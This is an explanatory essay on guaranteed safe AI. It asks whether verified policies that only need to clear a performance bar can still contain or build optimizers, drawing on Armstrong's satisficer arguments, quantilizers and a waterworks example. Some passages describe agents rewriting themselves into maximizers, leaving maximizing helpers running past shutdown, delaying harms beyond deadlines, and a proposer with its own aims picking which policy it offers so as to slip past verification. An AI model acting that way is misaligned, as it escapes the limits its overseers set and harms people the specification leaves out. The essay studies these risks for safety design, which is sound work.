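# Do good-enough performance bars and behavioural proofs bound a controller that contains an optimizer?

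## Verified policies, performance bars and search inside a policy

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers deploy an AI system only with a proof that limits how likely the system is to cause harm. The proof holds relative to a mathematical description of the world and a formal statement of what counts as acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and argued that testing alone cannot give comparable assurance, since testers may fail to find the inputs on which a system goes wrong. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between 10 and 100 full-time workers.

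A proof of this kind usually leaves the developer many systems to choose from. The obvious choice is the best performer, but the developer could instead accept any system that reaches a pass mark, hoping that a system that doesn't need to excel won't need to do anything drastic. However, a system that merely passes may still contain a process that searches for the best option.

### The parts, in a water supply

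A town draws its water from a river, treats it and pumps it to a tank on a hill. Every fifteen minutes a computer reads the tank level, the pressure in the mains and the chlorine concentration, then sets the pump speeds and the chlorine dose. A *policy* is a rule that maps everything observed so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. "Run the pumps at full speed whenever the tank is less than half full" is a policy, and so is a billion-parameter neural network that takes the same readings. The *controller* is the policy that the utility deploys.

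The *world model* is the mathematical description of how actions affect the world. For the waterworks, it includes equations for flow and pressure, the rate at which chlorine decays, and some account of how much water people use. Nobody can predict water use exactly, but the modellers don't need to. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to return a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and they suggest treating human behaviour as a range of possibilities, each of which the proof must cover. For the waterworks, that range might include every demand curve between those for a wet Sunday and the peak of a heatwave. An *out-of-model situation* is a real situation that the model does not represent or gets wrong, such as a digger cutting through a main when the model does not include burst mains.

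A *safety specification* formally states which courses of events are acceptable. The town's might require that for the next thirty days the tank never falls below one metre and the chlorine at the tap stays within the legal limits. The scheme needs a world model because these are conditions on outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, we can check only which outputs follow which inputs.

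The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, relative to the world model, a limit on the chance that a policy breaks the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The low grades cover ad hoc tests and standard test suites, and the middle grades cover automated attempts to provoke failures. At grade 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, which means the true probability of failure in the model never exceeds the stated figure. At grade 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees require grade 8 or higher. The definitions that follow assume a sound bound.

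Let Π be the set of all policies, M the set of admitted world models, φ the specification and ε the highest chance of a breach that the town will tolerate. The *verified set* contains every policy whose worst-case chance of a breach, over all the models in M, is at most ε:

V(ε) = { π ∈ Π : sup over m ∈ M of Pr[π breaks φ in m] ≤ ε }

The town also wants the controller to be worth having. Let J(π) be the expected score of policy π, here the percentage it saves on electricity compared with the present pumping schedule. (With several models in M someone must decide whether J refers to one reference model or to the worst of them; either will do here.) The *performance bar*, τ, is the minimum expected score that a policy must reach. The *accepted set* contains the verified policies that reach it:

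A(ε, τ) = { π ∈ V(ε) : J(π) ≥ τ }

Some invented figures show the two conditions at work. M holds three models, ε is 0.1% and τ is 5%.

| Policy | Breach, normal month | Breach, heatwave | Breach, pump failure | Electricity saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.20% | 9% | not verified |
| B | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 1% | verified, below the bar |
| C | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 6% | accepted |
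| D | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 11% | accepted |

Policy A fails because the definition uses the worst case across the three models. It would pass if the verifier averaged over the models instead, since its mean chance of a breach is about 0.083%.

A *maximizer* is an agent or procedure that picks the option with the highest expected score, which in this table is D. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level, so it would accept C or D, perhaps whichever came up first. Both terms can apply to the procedure that selects a policy and, separately, to the policy it selects.

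In practice nobody can list all policies, so a *proposer*, often a trained AI system, generates candidates and the verifier checks them. The *acceptance rate*, α, is the share of the proposer's candidates that are in the accepted set. If one candidate in ten thousand is in the set, α is 0.0001. A real verifier may also run out of time on a policy that meets the limit, so V(ε) can contain policies that have no certificate.

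Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to settle for τ when D is available, in a footnote about specifications. They want a ceiling on how well a system can satisfy a specification, so that the system can satisfy it completely, which relieves "optimisation pressure". For example, a controller that has kept a tank's level above one metre for thirty days cannot score better by keeping it higher. A performance bar extends the same reasoning to usefulness. This reasoning is a design intuition, and the footnote offers no theorem about what a system does once it has reached the ceiling.

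### From a 2022 draft to ARIA's programme

The design goes back to a December 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in which David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed separating three jobs that a single AI system would otherwise do together: learning a model of the world and of what people want from it, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error against a score, would find candidate policies. A simulator would feed it pessimistic runs to find ways the current policy could go wrong. A model checker would then establish bounds on the policy's performance, with help from AI heuristics that could affect how long the check takes but not its correctness.

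The draft already leans towards "good enough" criteria. Dalrymple wanted safety features with a maximum value of zero, and he conjectured that existential safety would be highly probable if all of them were near zero. But the last step of selection is still an optimization, in which a "bargaining solver" calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and picks a Pareto-optimal compromise, meaning that no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse.

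A commenter on Dalrymple's post raised a similar question, writing that the policy that emerged from such a proof would probably be a highly capable general AI. The commenter argued that if the plan worked, there should also be a toy example in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem perform some new and milder kind of optimization. The commenter believed that Dalrymple agreed and had this demonstration on his to-do list.

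In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that the draft was largely outdated. Its replacement was *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK. ARIA's launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed the thesis in May 2024 and supplied the formal version. It defines a guaranteed safe system as a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, and requires only that the verifier's result for that policy fall in a permissible range. The definition doesn't rank policies, so a developer can deploy any verified policy or add a performance bar.

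The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had beaten his expectations. He now expected many of the machine-learning capabilities that ARIA had meant to fund to arrive without its help. ARIA cancelled that £18m part of the programme and later dropped a planned second round of projects on AI control of physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second version of the thesis, Ammann put the £18m into tools for AI-assisted proof and said that the programme had also changed because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

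According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by late 2026 the programme had a budget of £59m, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become technical advisor. Eight new projects worth £22m are to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page also lists a rolling call for security-critical software, in which an outside team attacks each verified system. The programme ends in 2027.

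A verified AI controller for a waterworks is therefore further from ARIA's immediate plans than it was in 2024, though Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations among possible applications. She also describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, whose joint behaviour is certified against "safety, robustness, and performance specifications". Performance in that phrase is a condition to meet, as τ is.

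### Where an optimizer can sit

The proposer is usually an optimizer, but it stays on the developer's computers. The deployed controller can introduce optimization in three other places.

One is the policy's own computation. Suppose that every quarter of an hour policy D simulates five thousand pumping plans for the coming day, ranks them by cost and carries out the first step of the cheapest. This is *internal search*, which is computation inside a policy that generates alternatives, predicts their results and ranks them. Control engineers have used methods like this for decades, and there is nothing sinister about them. But a large lookup table could, in principle, produce the same pump settings without searching. Every figure in the table of policies above records a *behavioural property*, which depends only on which actions follow which observations. Whether D searches is a *mechanism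 property*, which depends on how it computes its actions, and it can differ between two policies with identical behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a strength that their guarantee holds even for a system that nobody can interpret.

The policy can also build something that contains an optimizer. A water controller with a network connection and a budget might commission a separate program to trade electricity on its behalf, and that program might maximize its profits without limit. The controller's own computation could still be very simple. Stuart Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may build a maximizer applies here. In the 2022 architecture, the top-level policy normally works this way, handing work to short-lived task policies and writing their reward functions itself. In a 2023 explanation of the plan, proofread by Dalrymple, Kolly and Segerie wrote that the top-level policy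 could function almost like an artificial general intelligence. They gave example time limits of a week for that policy and a minute for the agents below it, which would train on rewards that turn negative if they fail to shut down in time.

The remaining place is a rewritten version of the policy. Whether the proof covers a rewrite depends largely on where the modellers draw the line around the controller. If the controller learns from each day's readings by a fixed update rule, the rule belongs to the policy, because a policy maps the whole history to the next action, and the proof can cover it. If the controller can overwrite its program file, the rewrite is an event in the world, and the world model has to represent the machine on which the controller runs. For practical reasons, davidad preferred to specify a "Cartesian boundary", which puts the agent outside the world it acts on. Such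 a model has no state in which the controller's code has changed, unless somebody adds that code to the model.

### What "bounded" can mean

People who call a controller bounded may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean *limited harm as specified*, that is, the chance of a breach is at most ε in every admitted model. Membership of the verified set means only this.

They may mean *limited effect on everything else*. The town's specification covers the tank and the chlorine but not the river, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly while reducing the river to a trickle every August. The town can add river flow to the specification, but it will then find it has left out something else, such as the price of electricity or the neighbouring town's wells. Dalrymple and colleagues mention much more conservative specifications, under which an AI would have no incentive to influence any part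 of the external world, but a pumping station cannot meet such a specification.

Or they may mean *limited search effort*, which is a limit on how many alternatives the controller examines, how far ahead it looks, and how much computation it spends on finding a better plan. This is a property of the mechanism, and it neither implies the other two nor follows from them. A controller that follows a stored table can empty a wetland without searching at all, while a planner that examines a million plans an hour changes very little if it can only move one valve by one per cent.

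Kolly and Segerie list six kinds of boundedness that the 2022 plan would ideally combine. An agent would work for a limited time, within one subsystem and at one level of abstraction. It would delegate detailed perception and movement to smaller agents, need the agreement of other policies, and respect the boundaries of existing entities. Most of these restrict what an agent can affect or for how long. Delegation comes closest to limiting search, but it moves computation elsewhere without capping the total.

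Suppose the town deploys the first policy that its proposer finds in A(ε, τ), and that this policy contains an optimizer, builds something that contains one, or is later rewritten to contain one. The proof establishes the limit ε on specified harm for the models in M. Does accepting a score of τ, when higher scores were available, also limit the effects that the specification omits, or the amount of search? Does the limit on specified harm still hold when the optimizer meets a situation outside M?

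## Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

The term *satisficing* comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), it means more than approximating optimization with less computation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubted that satisficers are any safer than maximizers, because a satisficer may reach its target by becoming, or building, a maximizer.

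### The 2011 argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) imagined an agent whose utility, U, is the number of paperclips it makes. A maximizer would use everything it could reach to raise the expected number. A satisficer with a target of 9 would stop once the expected number reached 9, for example once it was 90% sure of having built 10.

Armstrong began by comparing two worlds that differ only in how one agent, A, makes decisions:

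E[U, if A maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if A satisfices U]

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U. A satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected U. Armstrong made an exception for worlds in which other agents punish A for being a maximizer.

Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its target. It could also turn itself into a maximizer, which would carry out that strategy or find a better one. Armstrong considered this easier because the strategy may be complicated, while a self-improving agent can easily change its own code. He concluded that unless designers have ruled out every variant of this move, we should assume satisficers are "as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers".

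A commenter objected to the inequality, arguing that a satisficer may be more risk-averse. Armstrong agreed, but replied that this is what makes it worse at maximizing expected utility. His reply is correct, but only because the inequality is close to true by definition. The argument depends mostly on the claim that conversion is easy, which varies with how the agent works. If the agent already generates plans and estimates their results, it may need to change only the line of code that stops the search at the first plan that passes. An agent that follows a stored table has no search to extend, so it would have to write a planner from scratch.

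### Sally's game show

An agent that can reach its target by ordinary means doesn't need to turn itself into a maximizer. The commenter BruceyB described a case where ordinary means fall short, and Armstrong added a reference to it in his post.

Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows all this before the toss, and she knows that she will accept the 9 if she wins, because it meets her target.

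- If she stays a satisficer, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.
- If she becomes a maximizer, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

She rewrites herself because switching meets the target and staying as she is does not. Choosing between the prizes at random wouldn't help. If she accepts the 9 with probability p, her expected total is 9 − p/2, which reaches the target only when p is zero.

However, she doesn't have to become a maximizer. A satisficer with a target of 10 would also refuse the first prize, and so would an agent with one extra rule, "never take the first prize". So the example shows that a satisficer sometimes has to change, and that becoming a maximizer is one change that works. Other commenters noted that an agent able to commit to its whole strategy before the toss could get the 9 without rewriting anything.

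Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls a way of thinking reflectively stable if an agent that has it will build only successors that share it. He holds that satisficing is not stable, because a satisficer may approve a maximizer, but that it is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer will approve another satisficer. Armstrong, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, denied that it is reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. Yudkowsky is right wherever a copy of the agent would reach the target, but in Sally's game a copy gets only 8.5, so Armstrong is right there.

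### What the target applies to

Several commenters thought Armstrong had defined a satisficer badly. His agent checks whether the expected number of paperclips reaches 9. They preferred an agent that maximizes the expected value of a paperclip count capped at 9, and the two agents judge gambles very differently.

| Plan | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
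| 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, otherwise none | 10 | almost 0 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all three plans, including the absurd last one. An agent that uses the capped count chooses the first plan. It would also refuse to turn itself into a maximizer of U, because that maximizer would choose the last plan. In Sally's game, the capped count is 8.5 whichever prize she takes, so she has no reason to switch.

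Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped count is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. Satisficers tend to become maximizers under his definition and are maximizers from the start under his opponent's, so he thought the remaining dispute was only about words. His opponent largely accepted this.

The capped agent can never be quite certain that it has nine paperclips, so it can always raise its expected count a little by checking again. Armstrong thought an agent with the goal of having exactly nine might take over the universe to build better ways of counting them. The forum question *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026) sets this kind of worry aside because current models are satisficers that don't seem to reason about minimizing uncertainty. This informal observation about current models doesn't cover a system built to maximize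 a capped score.

The performance bar for verified policies is a condition on an expected score, J(π) ≥ τ, so it fits Armstrong's definition. A pumping policy can therefore clear a bar of 5% by saving 60% of the electricity in one month out of ten and nothing in the other nine, because its expected saving is 6%.

### A satisficer that is already above its target

Another commenter asked why a satisficer should change if its expected utility already exceeds the target. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining a satisficer always met the target, he added, the agent would have no reason to change and would never get anything done.

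This answers only part of the objection. If an agent has found an ordinary plan that meets its target, its criterion neither favours nor forbids converting itself into a maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that an agent below its target could make the decisions a maximizer would make without changing its code. The effects on people would be much the same as if it had converted.

Armstrong said he had tried to keep the agent a satisficer by requiring it to stay above the target in future, but couldn't get it to work. Once the agent's expected utility reaches the target, it can blind itself or turn itself off. It then gets no new information, so its estimate can never fall.

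### The helper that carries on

An agent that cannot edit its own code may still be able to start another program. Tim Tyler, commenting on Armstrong's post, considered this the real problem. Building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a target, and the helper may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs. Suppose the paperclip agent tells an automated factory to make as many paperclips as possible. Once nine have arrived, the satisficer places no value on making a tenth or on preventing one, so it has no reason to cancel the order.

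Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* had already discussed a similar difficulty with a machine that should switch itself off at a set time. The designer must say what counts as the machine, which may by then have built other machines and hired contractors. The designer must also decide whether the machine should care about what happens after it is off. If it does, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to look after its interests. If it doesn't, it can push its harmful side effects past the deadline. For example, an agent with no interest in anything after 2100 might delay the harm from its waste until after that year.

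Tyler proposed a quiet period before the switch-off, in which the machine gains utility only by not doing what it did before. This gives it a reason to call off its helpers. It should also treat any machine it has built as part of itself, keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. Tyler believed that measures like these would make many runaway scenarios fairly easy to avoid. The negative rewards for late shutdown in the 2022 open agency plan have the same purpose. But all these measures depend on the designer recognizing a helper in whatever form it takes, and a helper need not be a maximizer. Another commenter gave the example of a self-replicating paperclip machine, which could follow quite simple rules and still be extremely dangerous.

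The maximizing part could also be inside the agent. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that a satisficer with little power to modify itself might still create non-satisficing cognitive machinery, in its surroundings or within itself. If the machinery were internal, the agent's outer rule would still be to accept any plan that reaches the target, but the part that proposes plans would search for the best one.

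### Two reasons to stop searching

Armstrong expected a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer because doing so is easy. But ease plays no part in the rule "accept any action whose expected utility reaches 9". Ease matters only if the agent finds easy plans first or counts effort against a plan. These are different designs, and the philosopher David Schmidtz had drawn the relevant distinction two decades earlier.

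Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, considered house hunters who see one house at a time. A satisficer stops when she finds a good enough house. Another buyer may stop because further search isn't worth its cost, which Schmidtz called a subtler kind of optimizing. Suppose another week of viewings has a 10% chance of turning up a house worth £20,000 more to the buyer, and costs £3,000 in rent and lost time. The expected gain is £2,000, so the optimizer stops. If the week cost only £500, she would keep looking. A satisficer who had found a good enough house would stop in either case, and wouldn't need to know the odds.

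An AI system that stops searching to save computing resources will therefore search further when computation requires fewer of them. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed defining a satisficer as an agent that maximizes paperclips minus a penalty for optimizing. By Schmidtz's test that agent is an optimizer, and it will build a maximizing helper whenever the extra paperclips outweigh the penalty. An agent that stops at "good enough" won't search further just because computation requires fewer resources. The option it settles on depends on the order in which it considers them, so it will turn itself into a maximizer if it considers doing so before it finds an ordinary plan that works.

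Schmidtz also denied that "good enough" can justify choosing an option one knows is worse. If a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at once and both are satisfactory, that is no reason to prefer the lower one. The philosopher Michael Slote thought such a choice could be rational. Sally makes this choice when she accepts 9 paperclips knowing that refusal would bring 10. If she had never heard of the second prize, becoming a maximizer would not raise her expected total. Her example therefore counts against satisficers that pass over better options they know about, and has less force against those that merely stop looking.

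A satisficer's standard doesn't have to be modest. Schmidtz's example is a person whose aim in life is to be a millionaire by thirty. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* describes a learning rule that tries neglected actions for as long as no action meets the set level. If that level is out of reach, the rule keeps exploring, so a satisficer with an impossible target can search as persistently as a maximizer.

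### Undefined behaviour

In March 2015 Armstrong revised his view, writing that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined, rather than that they "want" to become maximizers. The definition doesn't say what "minimum required" means, even though people picture a satisficer as an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal.

He imagined a satisficer that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button within a minute to make one paperclip. It could simply press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of its utility function, since the maximizer would press the button too. It could become a maximizer of many other functions, because for any function v, maximizing either v or −v will generally lead it to press the button. It could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Or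 it could rewrite itself as a machine that only presses buttons. Each of these options reaches 0.5, so each meets the satisficer's criterion.

Arbital gives a numerical example. If a policy has an expected utility of 0.98 and the target is 0.95, the agent can switch to a policy with zero expected utility with a probability of up to 3% and still meet the target, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95.

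One reader asked Armstrong why the agent would do anything so strange if it gained nothing from it. A satisficer could do so simply because it came upon the strange plan before settling on another. Another reader observed that the choice among several good options depends on the algorithm, not on the problem. An algorithm that proposes short plans first would press the button without ever considering the cream cheese. The button example therefore shows that the criterion gives no guarantee, but not how often anything bad would happen. Armstrong concluded that designers must deliberately build in any restraint they want. Six days later he posted two attempts to do so, *Defining a limited satisficer* and *Creating a satisficer*, both listed in the forum index *Satisficer*.

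Formal work on self-modification shows that a small tolerance for suboptimal choices can do a lot of damage. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) considers an agent that starts with an optimal policy, judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how self-modification will affect its later actions. The paper proves that any policy into which this agent modifies itself will also act optimally.

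Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, then studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. These agents discount the future, so each step of delay multiplies the value of utility by a factor γ below 1. A change that ruins the agent's performance in the distant future can therefore look almost free today. After t steps, the worst-case loss relative to an agent that hasn't modified itself is

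min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility available from any point on. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss starts at 0.01 out of a possible 10 and can reach the full 10 by step 67. An agent with a slightly wrong model of the world that still chooses optimally by that model does not deteriorate over time.

These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself without limit and has no human to correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly, and their agents decay into poor performers, not maximizers of the original goal. But the result supports Armstrong's revised view, since the slack meant to make an agent mild also gives it room to change into something else.

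### An agent with a ceiling

Armstrong returned to the subject in April 2017 with *Agents that don't become maximisers*, where he explained that a satisficer scores an option 1 if its expected utility reaches a target and 0 if it doesn't. This score never falls as expected utility rises, so whenever any option passes, the option with the highest expected utility passes too. The score can exclude the maximizer only if it falls again somewhere above the target.

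*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* gives the example of a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. The agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and must pick one as its utility. It gets ⅔ on average if it always picks the larger, ⅓ if it always picks the smaller, and ½ if it tosses a coin. If the limits are just below and just above ½, the coin toss is acceptable and both extremes are not, so the agent has no immediate reason to become a maximizer. But if the limits are just around ⅔, only policies close to maximizing are acceptable.

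In the companion post, Armstrong showed that such an agent may not fit any utility function. Three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, the agent chooses between the other two, and its expected utility must be between 4 and 6. An agent with a consistent ranking of the three actions averages 1.7, 3.3, 6.7 or 8.3, depending on the ranking, all outside that range. An agent that prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0 averages exactly 5, but no expected utility maximizer has circular preferences like these.

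The ceiling still doesn't make the agent safe. Armstrong noted that it permits a random mixture of an extreme policy and a useless one. If the best possible utility is 1 and the limits lie around ½, the agent may toss a coin to decide between seizing every resource in reach and doing nothing. He also called the design highly unstable and expected the agent to rewrite itself into something else very quickly. Later proposals, such as *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, also have the agent aim for a target value instead of a minimum.

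### What the argument proves

Take an agent that accepts any action with an expected utility of at least θ, and suppose it can install a maximizer of the same utility function. Let *m* be the expected utility of installing the maximizer, after subtracting the utility lost in installing it and allowing for how others will react. Let *b* be the expected utility of the best plan that doesn't involve installing it. If *m* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ θ, then *m* ≥ θ, so installing the maximizer is acceptable to the agent.

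This proves only that the agent is permitted to install the maximizer. It has to do so only if nothing else reaches θ, and Sally could reach her θ with a higher target or an extra rule. The premises also don't give the probability that an agent will install one. Armstrong's claim that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers therefore also depends on which acceptable actions an agent tends to find first.

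The proof also assumes that the agent can install something. A water controller that outputs only pump speeds and a chlorine dose can't do this, unless someone has left a way to reach other software through those outputs. A controller with a network connection and a budget has many ways to do it.

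## Choosing any good-enough policy from a verified set

The engineers at the waterworks may select a maximizer even if their controller outputs only pump speeds and a chlorine dose. Suppose they check the proposer's candidates as they arrive and deploy the first one in the accepted set. The satisficer is now the selection procedure, and its options are whole policies. Armstrong's agent had to rewrite itself or start another program to produce a maximizer, but here the proposer can supply one ready-made for the engineers to install.

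### The best verified policy always passes

Suppose the accepted set contains some policy π, and let π* be the verified policy with the highest score. Then

J(π*) ≥ J(π) ≥ τ

so π* is in the accepted set too. Raising the bar removes weaker policies and leaves π* in place for as long as anything passes. In the waterworks table, a bar of 5% accepts C and D, a bar of 10% accepts only D, and no bar accepts C without D.

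Sometimes a verified set has no best policy, for example when its policies save 11%, 11.5%, 11.67% and so on, approaching 12% without reaching it. Any bar below 12% then accepts policies arbitrarily close to 12%, and the conclusion is much the same.

The proof concerns the best *verified* policy, π*. It shows that if a policy searches for the cheapest verified way to run the pumps, and finds it, no performance bar will reject that policy while accepting another verified one. The verifier, not the bar, excludes a policy that saves 30% by letting the tank run dry. The proof doesn't show that π* has to search, since a stored table that produced the same actions would have the same score.

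A policy can also pass while maximizing something other than J, as in Armstrong's button example. One that maximizes the water company's share price will pass if it happens to save 5% on electricity and stays within the specification. A ceiling on J, like the one in Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, would exclude π*, but it could still admit a policy that maximizes the share price and saves a moderate amount of electricity.

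The discussion so far concerns which policies are admitted to the verified set. The selection procedure doesn't rank π* above C, and if C arrives first, the engineers deploy C and never see D. How often they end up with an optimizer depends on which policies the proposer offers them.

### What the proposer offers

Suppose the proposer generates 1,000 candidates, of which 100 use internal search. The pass rates below are invented.

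| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers that pass | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Others that pass | 540 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Acceptance rate, α | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| Searchers' share of accepted candidates | 15% | 67% |

At the low bar, the engineers have a 15% chance of deploying a searcher, not much higher than the 10% chance from picking at random among all the candidates. At the high bar the chance rises to 67%, because nearly all the other candidates fail while only slightly fewer searchers pass.

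Checking multiplies the odds of drawing a searcher by the ratio of the two pass rates. Before any checking, the odds are 1 to 9. At the high bar, a searcher is 18 times as likely to pass as another candidate (90% against 5%), so the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. If both pass rates fell by the same factor, the odds would still be 2 to 1.

The ratio can also favour policies that don't search. A program that simulates thousands of plans may be harder to verify than a stored table, and the verifier will reject it if time runs out. If only 10% of the policies that search passed at the low bar, they would make up less than 2% of the accepted candidates. Measurements of search in trained policies can help determine the real pass rates.

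### A limit on bad policies

We can limit the share of unwanted policies without knowing their pass rate. Let p be the share of the proposer's candidates that are bad, where "bad" can mean whatever the engineers want to avoid, such as using internal search or draining the river. If they deploy the first candidate that passes, and the proposer draws each candidate independently from the same distribution, then

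P(bad given accepted) = P(bad and accepted) / α ≤ p / α

For the searchers above, p is 10%, so the limit is 16% at the low bar and 74% at the high one. Both are close to the true shares because nearly all the searchers pass. Once the acceptance rate α falls below p, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. If α is one in ten thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a proposer that produces fewer than one bad policy in a million.

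The verifier can lower this limit. Only bad policies that pass verification matter, so p can be replaced by the share of candidates that are both bad and verified. If one candidate in 1,000 is bad and α is 1%, the limit is 10%. It falls to 1% if the verifier rejects nine out of ten bad candidates. However, the verifier won't reject a policy for draining the river if the specification leaves out the river.

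A developer could instead draw N candidates and deploy the best verified one. The chance that it is bad is at most Np, since at least one of the N would have to be bad. When N is 1/α, this limit equals the one for the good-enough bar. A good-enough bar that one candidate in ten thousand can clear is therefore about as selective as picking the best of ten thousand. The bar has an advantage when computation becomes cheaper. A developer who wants the best policy will then draw more candidates, and Np will rise. With a fixed bar and an unchanged proposer, the developer finds an acceptable policy sooner and the limit stays the same.

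### Quantilizers and the need for a trusted source

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had derived a limit of the same form for a design called a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer takes a distribution over actions, γ, based for example on how likely a human is to perform each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Taylor showed that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of following γ, so the factor is 10 for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%. The 1/q corresponds to the 1/α above.

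A quantilizer fixes the fraction α of candidates that qualify, whereas a performance bar fixes the minimum score, which then determines α. Deploying the first policy that passes is, apart from ties, the same as quantilizing over the proposer's verified candidates. But because the developer doesn't choose α, they may discover only after a long run of failures that the factor 1/α is enormous.

Choosing a whole policy does avoid a weakness Taylor found in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that draws afresh from the top 10% at every step can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely as it was under γ, and a harmful run of three 1,000 times as likely. The factor of 10 could apply at each of the 2,880 decisions the water controller makes in thirty days, but it applies only once if the engineers choose one policy at the start.

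MIRI also considered the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Maximizing may be a good way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution γ. Similarly, if a proposer rarely generates policies that contain an optimizer, such policies will rarely be deployed. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

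Everything then depends on γ. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human demonstrators. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the town's human operators had regularly drained the river, somebody would have noticed and put it in the specification. Their record is therefore some evidence that harms missing from the specification are rare when they work as they usually do. A newly trained proposer has no such record, and may use methods that no operator has tried.

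The engineers could try to measure p. If they inspect n candidates and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. To show that p is below one in a million, they would need to inspect about three million candidates and recognize every bad one. But if they can do that, they can inspect the policy that passed instead. So p/α is most useful when the engineers have some general reason to trust the proposer.

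Guaranteed safe AI is attractive largely because it does not need such a reason. Dalrymple and colleagues are agnostic about how developers produce the core AI system, since the verifier checks the result. That works for harms the specification covers. For other harms, the limit p/α still depends on the proposer. If the proposer is a capable AI system with its own aims, it might choose which policy to offer first, and p could then be 100%. The limit also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it would no longer apply if the engineers kept training the proposer on the verifier's verdicts. They would have to measure p again for each new version.

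### How high to set the bar

Even with a trusted source, the designer must decide how high to set the bar. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that chooses among states whose observed reward is at least δ, when some observations are false. If K states reach δ and q corrupt states have a true reward of zero, the average true reward is at least (1 − q/K) × δ.

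Take 1,000 states with observed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten of them corrupt. The worst case is that all ten pass.

| Bar, δ | States that pass | Corrupt share, at worst | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 50% | 0.49 |

The guarantee is highest at 0.9. A lower bar accepts too many mediocre states, while with a higher one, half the accepted states may be corrupt. The same could happen with pumping policies if a few score high only because of an error in the world model. But calculating the best bar requires knowing how many states are corrupt.

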